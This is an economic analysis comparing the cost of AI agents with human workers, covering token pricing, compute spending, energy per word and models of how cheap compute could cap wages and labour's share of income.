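METR has also tried to measure directly an agent's "expenditure horizon", which The Decoder describes as the amount of spending at which the agent becomes more expensive than people for the same gain. The task was to speed up a program that people had already optimised heavily. METR estimated that people needed about 16 hours for each further 1% of speed, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour. It gave six models up to $10,000 per run, and their horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300.

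AI did much worse here than on the software tasks, where it cost a tenth as much as humans, probably because the tasks differ. The software tasks had known solutions, whereas most of the easy improvements here had already been made. Most of the human time also went into ideas that didn't work, and METR calls its estimate of the human cost very uncertain. The six models included GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, which their makers have since replaced with better ones.

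Both kinds of study can make AI look cheaper than it would be in a real job. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that its human times are closer to what a new hire or outside contractor would take than to what someone who knows the work well would take. An experienced employee would finish sooner, which lowers h. METR's tasks also come with clear instructions and results that a program can score. Much office work has neither, so AI would probably succeed less often and its work would take longer to check.

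### Cheaper tokens and larger bills

Token prices have fallen much faster than hardware prices. Milkweed reports that the price of a million tokens from a model of about GPT-4's quality fell from roughly $40 to $0.10 in less than two years, a factor of 400. At the 49% annual growth that Epoch AI measured, the hardware performance a dollar buys would have a little more than doubled in that time. The rest of the price drop must come from more efficient models, better use of each chip and lower profit margins.

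Woolf's record shows that list prices kept falling in 2026. Each cell gives the prices of new input, output and cached input, in that order, in dollars per million tokens.

| Model line | Mid-2026 | End of September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Sol (5.6, then 6.1) | 5 / 30 / 0.50 | 2 / 10 / 0.10 |
| OpenAI Luna (5.6, then 6) | 1 / 6 / 0.10 | 0.10 / 0.50 / 0.01 |
| Anthropic Opus (5, then 5.5) | 5 / 25 / 0.50 | 4 / 20 / 0.20 |
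| Anthropic Fable (5, then 5.1) | 10 / 50 / 1 | 10 / 50 / 0.25 |

A price cut doesn't necessarily mean a model has become cheaper to run. Anthropic said that Opus 5.5 needs less computing than Opus 5. But OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80% in July, only a month after announcing the model. By OpenAI's own comparison, Luna would have offered less quality for the money than the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro without the cut. Competition probably explains a good part of that reduction.

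The third price matters most for agents. At every step, an agent sends the model the whole conversation so far, and the company charges a low rate for text it has already processed and stored in a cache. Woolf estimates that these repeated readings make up 96% to 99% of the token costs of coding agents.

For example, suppose an agent takes 1,000 steps, each of which adds 400 tokens of new input and 100 tokens of output. The conversation grows to 500,000 tokens, and its average length over the session is half that. Because the model rereads the conversation at every step, it rereads about 250 million tokens in total.

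| | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 | GPT-6.1 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rereading 250 million tokens | $250 | $62.50 | $25 |
| 400,000 tokens of new input | $4 | $4 | $0.80 |
| 100,000 tokens of output | $5 | $5 | $1 |
| Total | $259 | $71.50 | $26.80 |

The output, which the simple FLOPs-per-token calculation describes, makes up less than a tenth of the bill in every column. A session with twice as many steps would need about four times as much rereading, so when employers give agents longer tasks, the cost per task can rise even while the price of every kind of token falls.

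Employers are also buying far more tokens. Woolf cites data from Vercel, a company that passes customers' requests to many models. The average cost per token on its service fell to 43.3% of the April level by October, but total spending rose, so customers must have used more than 2.3 times as many tokens. Woolf attributes this to models improving faster than they are getting cheaper, which leads people to find more uses for them.

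OpenAI's researchers are an extreme case. Tunguz (2026), an investor's blog, reports that the median researcher's spending rose from $14 a day in late March to over $600 by mid-August and $2,400 in October. Emberson's analysis for Epoch AI, *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, fits a trend to this growth. These figures use list prices, which were falling, so the number of tokens probably grew even faster than spending. The heaviest users now spend up to $23,000 a day, according to Udinmwen.

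### AI spending and payroll

In April 2026 Bryan Catanzaro, Nvidia's vice president of applied deep learning, told Axios that for his team "the cost of compute is far beyond the costs of the employees". Rogelberg's article presents this as evidence that AI is more expensive than human workers. It also cites Uber's chief technology officer, who said the company had used up its 2026 budget for AI coding tools by April.

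Neither example gives the cost of a unit of work, which is needed to tell whether AI is cheaper than people. For example, a team of ten people might cost $12,000 a day and use $24,000 of AI a day, twice as much as their salaries. If the AI does work that would otherwise take another 40 people, who would cost $48,000 a day, it costs half as much as they would.

Catanzaro's team is also unusual because it develops AI, and AI developers need computing power for experiments, much as chemists need laboratories. Some of the team's spending is presumably for such experiments, and extra employees could not replace it. Catanzaro was describing only his own team, not other employers.

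High spending doesn't show that AI is good value either. Uber had encouraged use of the tools with staff leaderboards, which reward use whether or not it helps. At OpenAI, agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day in October, but The Rundown AI notes that running time measures activity, not output quality. OpenAI's researchers still complained about the agents' judgement and "AI slop".

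Dividing the $2,400 by 5.7 eight-hour workdays gives a rough price of about $53 per agent-hour. The true average is probably higher, because the $2,400 is a median and a few people spend much more, whereas the 5.7 is a mean. The $53 is about a thousand times the five cents an hour estimated from the FLOP count alone for 50 tokens a second on owned hardware. Rereading accounts for a large part of the difference, along with the seller's margin and any computation the models need beyond that of the example's 100 billion parameters.

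OpenAI also asked 101 people how much of their team they would give up to keep their agents for three months. The median answer was 40%. If six people with agents are as productive as ten without, the agents save money when the wages of four people exceed the AI bill for six. At $2,400 per person per day, that bill is $14,400 a day, so a researcher would have to cost at least $3,600 a day, or about $900,000 a year. This is high but not absurd for a leading AI company, and the threshold is lower at OpenAI's own costs. However, the question was hypothetical.

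Most employers would find $2,400 a day hard to justify, but they don't have to spend that much. A company whose staff cost $42 an hour can use a cheaper model for the tasks that model does reliably, applying the test to each task separately. If the model succeeds 90% of the time at a task that takes a person three hours, and each attempt takes ten minutes to check, the company could pay up to $106 per attempt. The 1,000-step session on GPT-6.1 Sol would cost about a quarter of that. This calculation covers only whether the first employer saves money, not any effect on wages.

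### Energy per word

On energy, language models have already caught up with people by one measure. *More than MACs* divides the brain's 20 watts by the rate at which people speak:

20 joules per second × 60 seconds ÷ 200 words = 6 joules per word

The paper then converts published energy measurements of 12 language models on H100 and newer GPUs to energy per word, assuming two tokens per word. The models used clearly less energy per word than the brain.

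The figures for the 100-billion-parameter model agree with this. A B300 draws about 2,200 watts, including cooling and the rest of the server. At 30% of its peak speed, it would use about 0.7 joules per token, or 1.5 joules per word. This assumes batching, in which the GPU serves many users at once. If it served one user at a time, reading the weights would limit it to 80 tokens a second, and each word would take about 55 joules at full power, nine times the brain's figure.

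Using speech as the human standard favours people, because they write much more slowly than they talk. Someone who spends a 40-hour week on a 4,000-word report uses 720 joules of brain energy per word. But the comparison of joules per word also leaves out most of the tokens an agent processes. In the 1,000-step session, the agent reread 2,500 tokens for every one it wrote. A fair comparison would measure the energy each side uses to finish a whole task.

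The comparison also leaves out learning, where people have a very large advantage. According to the paper's calculations, 25 years of human life, at the whole body's 100 watts, use about as much energy as training a model with 10 billion parameters, a tenth the size of the model in the example.

Electricity accounts for little of the price. At six joules per word and the American industrial rate of 9.17 cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity for a million words costs 15 cents. GPT-6.1 Sol's list price for the same amount of output is $20.

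## What happens to wages and jobs when compute can do the work

Comparing the cost of AI with a worker's current wage assumes the wage is fixed, but it may change once many employers make the same comparison. Workers then compete with machines that anyone can rent, and the price of computing limits what employers will pay them.

### How compute caps a wage

Suppose software can do all of a job, and that it uses the hardware as efficiently as a brain would. An hour of the work then costs B × p, the brain estimate times the hourly price of one FLOP/s. An employer who would have to pay a person more than this will use the machine, and so will competing employers. People who want to go on doing the work must accept less or find something else, until:

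w ≤ B × p

Here w is the full hourly cost of employing someone, so the worker's pay is lower than w. If the software is less efficient than the brain, the cap rises in proportion.

| Compute needed | Cap at an owner's cost | Cap at H100 rental prices |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁵ FLOP/s | $4.80 an hour | $9.10 an hour |
| 10¹⁸ FLOP/s | $4,800 an hour | $9,100 an hour |

Both columns use late-2026 prices and realistic utilisation. A cap of $4.80 an hour is about a sixth of what the median full-time American worker earns, while a cap of $4,800 an hour would affect almost nobody. If hardware keeps improving at 49% a year, the lower cap falls to about 65 cents in five years.

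Wages can be well below the cap if many people compete for the same jobs. A worker with a low cap can get a higher one by moving to work that takes more compute to imitate.

### Restrepo's model

Pascual Restrepo, an economist at Yale, built a model of the whole economy in which this cap determines wages. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as knowing how to do every kind of valuable work with a finite amount of compute. For each kind of work:

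X = L + Q / α

X is the amount of work done, L is the human labour spent on it and Q is the compute. The requirement α is the compute needed to replace one unit of human labour. It corresponds to the brain estimate, but each kind of work has its own α. For some work, α may be so high that nobody automates it, even though people know how.

Restrepo also assumes that the world's compute grows without limit, and that doubling every kind of work doubles output. The results then depend on a distinction between two kinds of work:

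- **Bottleneck work** is essential to growth. Output can't keep growing unless the amount of this work grows too, or its value rises without limit. Restrepo's possible examples include producing energy, delivering goods and advancing science.
- **Supplementary work** is useful, but the economy can keep growing without more of it. Restrepo suggests crafts, hospitality, customer support and perhaps academic economics.

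In the long run, the economy automates all bottleneck work. People may still do some of it alongside machines, and they may keep some supplementary work to themselves. If all work is bottleneck work, total output becomes:

Y = A × (Q + Σ CEU(s) × H(s))

Q is now all the compute in the economy, and H(s) is the number of people with skill s. CEU(s), or "compute-equivalent units", is the compute needed to replace one such person at the most compute-intensive work they can do. A is the extra output from one more unit of compute, and also the price of that unit.

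Before AGI, people and computers make each other more productive. In this equation, their contributions instead add up, so a worker is worth as much as a certain quantity of extra chips. The competitive wage is A × CEU(s), which equals the cap. People doing supplementary work that nobody automates earn less than their cap, since otherwise automating the work would be profitable.

This wage doesn't grow with the economy. Output grows as fast as compute does, while A and CEU(s) settle at fixed values. Labour's share of national income can therefore be no higher than:

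Σ CEU(s) × H(s) ÷ (Q + Σ CEU(s) × H(s))

As compute (Q) grows, labour's share of income approaches zero, and nearly all income goes to the owners of compute. Restrepo suggests a universal income, or treating compute as a public resource and sharing its returns.

If AI can also do scientific research, output in the model grows (1 + 1/β) times as fast as compute, where β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. If β is 2, compute growth of 10% a year would produce output growth of 15%. Output would grow explosively only if compute did.

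**Whether workers end up poorer.** Restrepo concludes that total wages after AGI are at least as high as before it. If a small group of workers left the AGI economy and produced things the old way, they could still earn their old wages. If those wages were higher than what they earn in the AGI economy, their leaving would raise total output, which is impossible if markets already use everyone as productively as they can.

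This argument applies to workers as a group, so some may still lose. It also requires compute and labour to be the only scarce resources. If workers also need land or energy, they have to outbid data centres for them. Restrepo replies that the total of wages and income from land would still rise, but workers who own no land could be worse off.

In *Discussion*, a response to the paper, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) also object that Restrepo compares full automation with an economy that has no compute at all, whereas today's workers already use computers and benefit from them. It is unclear whether workers would gain by going from partial to full automation. The response cites evidence that wages have fallen when machines took over the tasks that required the most expertise.

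Press coverage has focused on the supplementary work. Fortune (2026) reported that, according to Restrepo, most human work won't be automated because it isn't important enough. The paper makes a weaker claim, calling this an "intriguing possibility" for much of today's work. This possibility is also less reassuring than it sounds, because people keep the work only while they do it for less than the compute would cost.

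### Gradual and sudden transitions

How wages reach the cap depends on what limits automation. If AI methods are ready but chips are scarce, employers first automate the tasks that need the least compute. Wages for a given skill may fall for a while as employers automate its easier tasks, but they change gradually, and total wages rise throughout.

If chips are plentiful and software is the obstacle, employers automate each task as soon as software can do it, and employment in that task drops at once. Workers whose remaining tasks are essential can earn very high wages for a time. When software can do the last of those tasks, their wages drop suddenly to the cap.

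*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, by Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, found a similar drop in wages, as summarised in Noahpinion's *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*. Human labour moves into a shrinking set of tasks but remains a valuable complement to machines. Once machines can do the last task, people become a poor substitute for them, and wages fall a long way, though not to zero. If even a few tasks always require a person, wages keep rising instead.

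Past wages are therefore a weak guide to future wages. The median American earned about 50% more in 2022 than in 1974, after inflation, despite decades of automation. But in Korinek and Suh's model, wages would also rise for most of the way to full automation.

Epoch AI's GATE model connects investment in compute to the share of tasks that AI can do, and feeds the extra output back into investment. Its estimate of the compute needed for the hardest tasks, about 3×10¹⁶ FLOP/s, implies a wage cap of about $144 an hour at late-2026 prices. That estimate could be a hundred times too high or too low, which puts the cap anywhere from $1.44 to $14,400 an hour, so we can't tell from the model whether the cap already affects the people who do those tasks.

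### Comparative advantage

A common reply to fears about AI and jobs is that people will always have a comparative advantage in something. Comparative advantage depends on what each producer gives up by doing a task, not on who does it better. In Noahpinion's example, an hour of work by an AI doctor produces $1,000 of value, while a human doctor produces only $200. But the same compute could produce $2,000 by running an AI electrical engineer. Using it for medicine would produce $1,000 less, so the human doctor keeps the job despite producing a fifth as much value as the AI doctor.

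The argument depends on a limit that applies to AI but not to people, such as compute, which a human doctor doesn't use. People must decide where to use compute, however much of it exists.

The example is consistent with the wage cap. Suppose one AI appointment is worth five human ones. Replacing an hour of the doctor's work then takes a fifth of the compute used for an AI appointment. That fifth could earn $400 in engineering, so the doctor's wage is capped at $400. Patients will pay at most $200, so the cap has no effect. Now suppose chips become more plentiful, and the compute for a whole AI appointment could earn only $500 in its best other use. The cap falls to $100, and the doctor has to halve the fee to stay in business. The doctor has a comparative advantage in medicine in both cases.

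Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* makes the general point that comparative advantage shows people can gain from specialising and trading, but doesn't show that the gain is enough to live on. The essay supports this with a standard equation for wages:

wage = a × T × Lᵃ⁻¹ × Kᵇ

T is the level of technology, L is labour, K is physical capital such as factories and railways, and a and b are fixed numbers. If AI can do any job, building more of it is like adding workers. With a = 0.6 and b = 0.4, ten times as much labour cuts wages by 60% if capital stays the same, but leaves them unchanged if capital also grows tenfold.

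Land can't grow in the same way. If land accounts for a tenth of production and b falls to 0.3, increasing labour and capital tenfold still cuts wages by about 21%. Technology would have to improve by 26% to make up the loss. The essay's author expects AI to speed up innovation enough to offset such losses for many years, but not for ever, because technology must eventually approach physical limits. The author guesses that wages have a one in three chance of falling below subsistence within 20 years and a two in three chance within 100. People could still live well on other income if that happened.

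Horses are the usual example of how comparative advantage can fail. They were still good at pulling things after motor vehicles arrived, but cities had better uses for the land their stables occupied and the time people spent looking after them. *On comparative advantage and AGI* notes that people still keep horses for entertainment, but far fewer of them. Noahpinion accepts the comparison and recommends limits on the land and energy that data centres can use. The essay says such limits may be unnecessary, because chips are expensive to make for reasons that have little to do with energy, such as the cost of a chip factory, which doubles about every four years.

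The main disagreement is over how the value of compute changes as it becomes abundant. Noahpinion argues that more AI makes society richer, that richer people want more of everything, and that compute's value in its best uses therefore rises without limit. In Restrepo's model, the additional compute also meets the additional demand, so its price settles at a constant. Under Noahpinion's argument, human pay would keep rising only if valuable new uses for compute appeared faster than factories could make chips.

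Restrepo also explains why no bottleneck work would be left entirely to people. If some were, the amount of work done by AI would keep growing while the amount done by people stayed fixed, which would hold back growth. It would soon be worth using some compute for the human work too. In trade theory, a very large country can likewise produce both goods itself and set the price at which a small country sells.

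### Scarce compute can cost far more than it takes to make

The $4.80 cap is based on the cost of owning the GPUs, but employers pay the market price. If AI could do a $30-an-hour job with 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, the employer would need about 1.7 B300 GPUs running at 30% of their peak speed. The employer could pay up to $18 an hour for each GPU, although owning one costs $2.88 an hour.

If GPUs were scarce, employers would bid the rent up towards $18 an hour. The compute would then cost nearly as much as the worker, and workers not yet replaced would keep their wages for the time being. GPU owners would receive the difference between rent and cost. At $18 an hour and 80% use, an installed GB300 GPU would earn back its $79,000 cost in about eight months, so manufacturers would have a strong incentive to make more. As supply grew, both the rent and the wage would fall towards the cap based on cost.

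There were signs of scarcity in 2026. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reported in May that the price of a GPU-hour had risen by about 30% that year. Chip customers were still asking for more capacity after TSMC, which makes most advanced AI chips, announced up to $56 billion of investment, according to Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch—and how will it affect chatbots?*

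Demand for tokens was also growing faster than the capacity of the world's chips to produce them. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimated that demand grows about tenfold a year and capacity 3.4-fold. It put capacity at 500 million to 20 billion output tokens per second, based on Nvidia's Blackwell chips and a large open model, and demand at 200 million to 4 billion. The lowest capacity figure is for requests with long inputs, which are typical of agents, so agents would run into a shortage first.

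These figures are rough. The glut in late November showed how quickly rental prices can fall, and a wage cap that follows them could fall just as fast.

### How many workers the world's chips could replace

Estimates of the world's AI compute are usually in H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* converts other chips into this unit by comparing their peak speeds on 8-bit numbers. Epoch AI estimates that manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, of which perhaps 16 million were running. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year, which suggests about 40 million running in late 2026.

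Liang (2026), in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*, reports that about 60 large sites hold 12 million H100-equivalents, or 27% of the world's deployed AI compute. That implies a similar total of 44 million worldwide, but some of those sites were still under construction.

At the H100's 16-bit speed of about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, forty million of them come to 4×10²² FLOP/s:

| | 10¹⁵ FLOP/s per worker | 10¹⁸ FLOP/s per worker |
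|---|---|---|
| Brains matched at peak speed | 40 million | 40,000 |
| Busy 80% of the time at 30% of peak | 9.6 million | 9,600 |
| The same, counted as 40-hour-a-week workers | 40 million | 40,000 |
| Share of the world's roughly 3.5 billion workers | 1.1% | 0.001% |

The first and third rows match because a machine that runs all week covers 4.2 working weeks, which happens to cancel the losses from idle time and slow running. Using 8-bit numbers would double every figure.

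Milkweed made a similar estimate from measurements of how much compute AI work takes. There were 4 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2024, and each hour of expert labour took half an H100-hour, so AI could have supplied 8 million hours of work per hour. Milkweed put this at about 1% of 1 billion knowledge workers. But chips can run all 168 hours of the week, so they could have matched about 34 million people working 40 hours a week.

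The same conversion applied to 40 million H100-equivalents gives about 340 million workers, a third of all knowledge workers. This is eight times the figure based on 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, because matching 10¹⁵ FLOP/s at realistic utilisation takes about four H100s, while this conversion uses half of one. Milkweed's rate covers only tasks that models could already do, so it probably overstates how much of a whole job the chips could take over.

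Employers couldn't use all of this compute. Epoch AI estimates that the five leading AI developers had less than half of it at the end of 2025. Companies use much of the rest to recommend videos and advertisements, or to run other kinds of AI. So if the 10¹⁵ estimate is right, even AI that could do every job would have replaced well under 1% of the world's workers in 2026. Stable employment in 2026 would therefore be weak evidence about what happens once chips are plentiful.

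If compute kept growing 2.6-fold a year, it would match the whole workforce in just under five years with a brain estimate of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s per worker, and in about twelve years with an estimate of 10¹⁸. Assuming that AI could do all the work, Restrepo's ceiling on labour's share of income would then be 50%, and would fall to 10% a little over two years later. The higher brain estimate is a thousand times the lower one, but it delays these dates by only about seven years.

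Growth that fast may not last. Epoch AI expected AI companies' capital spending to approach $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of world output. If the leading developers had to rely on growth in the world's total supply of compute, quadrupling their compute every year would require that spending to more than double annually, and only much faster economic growth could support that. Thompson and colleagues report that price-performance gains for ordinary processors slowed from 48% a year around 2000 to 8% by 2013, and warn that GPUs face the same physical limits.

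*Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* forecasts hundreds of millions of AI systems with traits such as stable goals and personalities by the early 2030s, and expects demand to limit their number more than compute. In its median forecast, most of these systems are companions, personal assistants and game characters. Replacements for office workers matter mainly in its less likely, high-growth scenarios.

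### What keeps substitution partial

If AI does 90% of the work in a job, each person can concentrate on the tenth it cannot do yet and produce up to ten times as much. Whether employers then need fewer people depends on how much more customers buy as prices fall. The cost of compute does not cap pay for the remaining tasks, which could become more valuable.

AI may also be able to do a task but cost more than a person. Thompson and colleagues cite Svanberg's study of computer vision, which found that people would remain cheaper for some tasks for decades even if automation costs halved every year. That estimate may now be too long, since general models have cut development costs.

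For physical work, the cap is the cost of the compute plus the cost of the robot. A robot that costs $100,000 and works 80 hours a week for three years would add $8 an hour before repairs, raising the cap from $4.80 to $12.80. Restrepo's model includes physical work by defining Q as a bundle of compute and energy that also runs machines, but robot factories may expand at a different rate from chip factories.

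**Checking and liability.** Six minutes of checking for each hour of the AI's work, at $42 an hour, adds $4.20 to the cap. If the employer must also pay for the AI's mistakes, and insuring against them costs $20 an hour more than insuring against a person's, the cap rises to $29. Where the law requires a qualified person to approve the work, at least that person's job remains, though one person may approve the output of many machines.

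Some jobs may stay with people because customers prefer a human. Sport is the clearest example, since spectators want to see human beings compete. Thompson and colleagues doubt that any amount of compute could replace an athlete. Restrepo doesn't think this is true of all jobs that involve dealing with people. An AI therapist that was always available and knew the patient perfectly might make up for its lack of a human touch, though it would need a lot of compute.

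If buyers insist on a person whatever the alternative, pay has no cap and can rise with the buyers' incomes. Noahpinion describes a hypothetical society so rich that people readily spend $300 on a haircut or $2,000 on a doctor's appointment. But a preference for people can raise the pay of those who already do such work without creating enough jobs for everyone else. For example, spectators will pay more to watch the best athletes, but they have limited time to watch.
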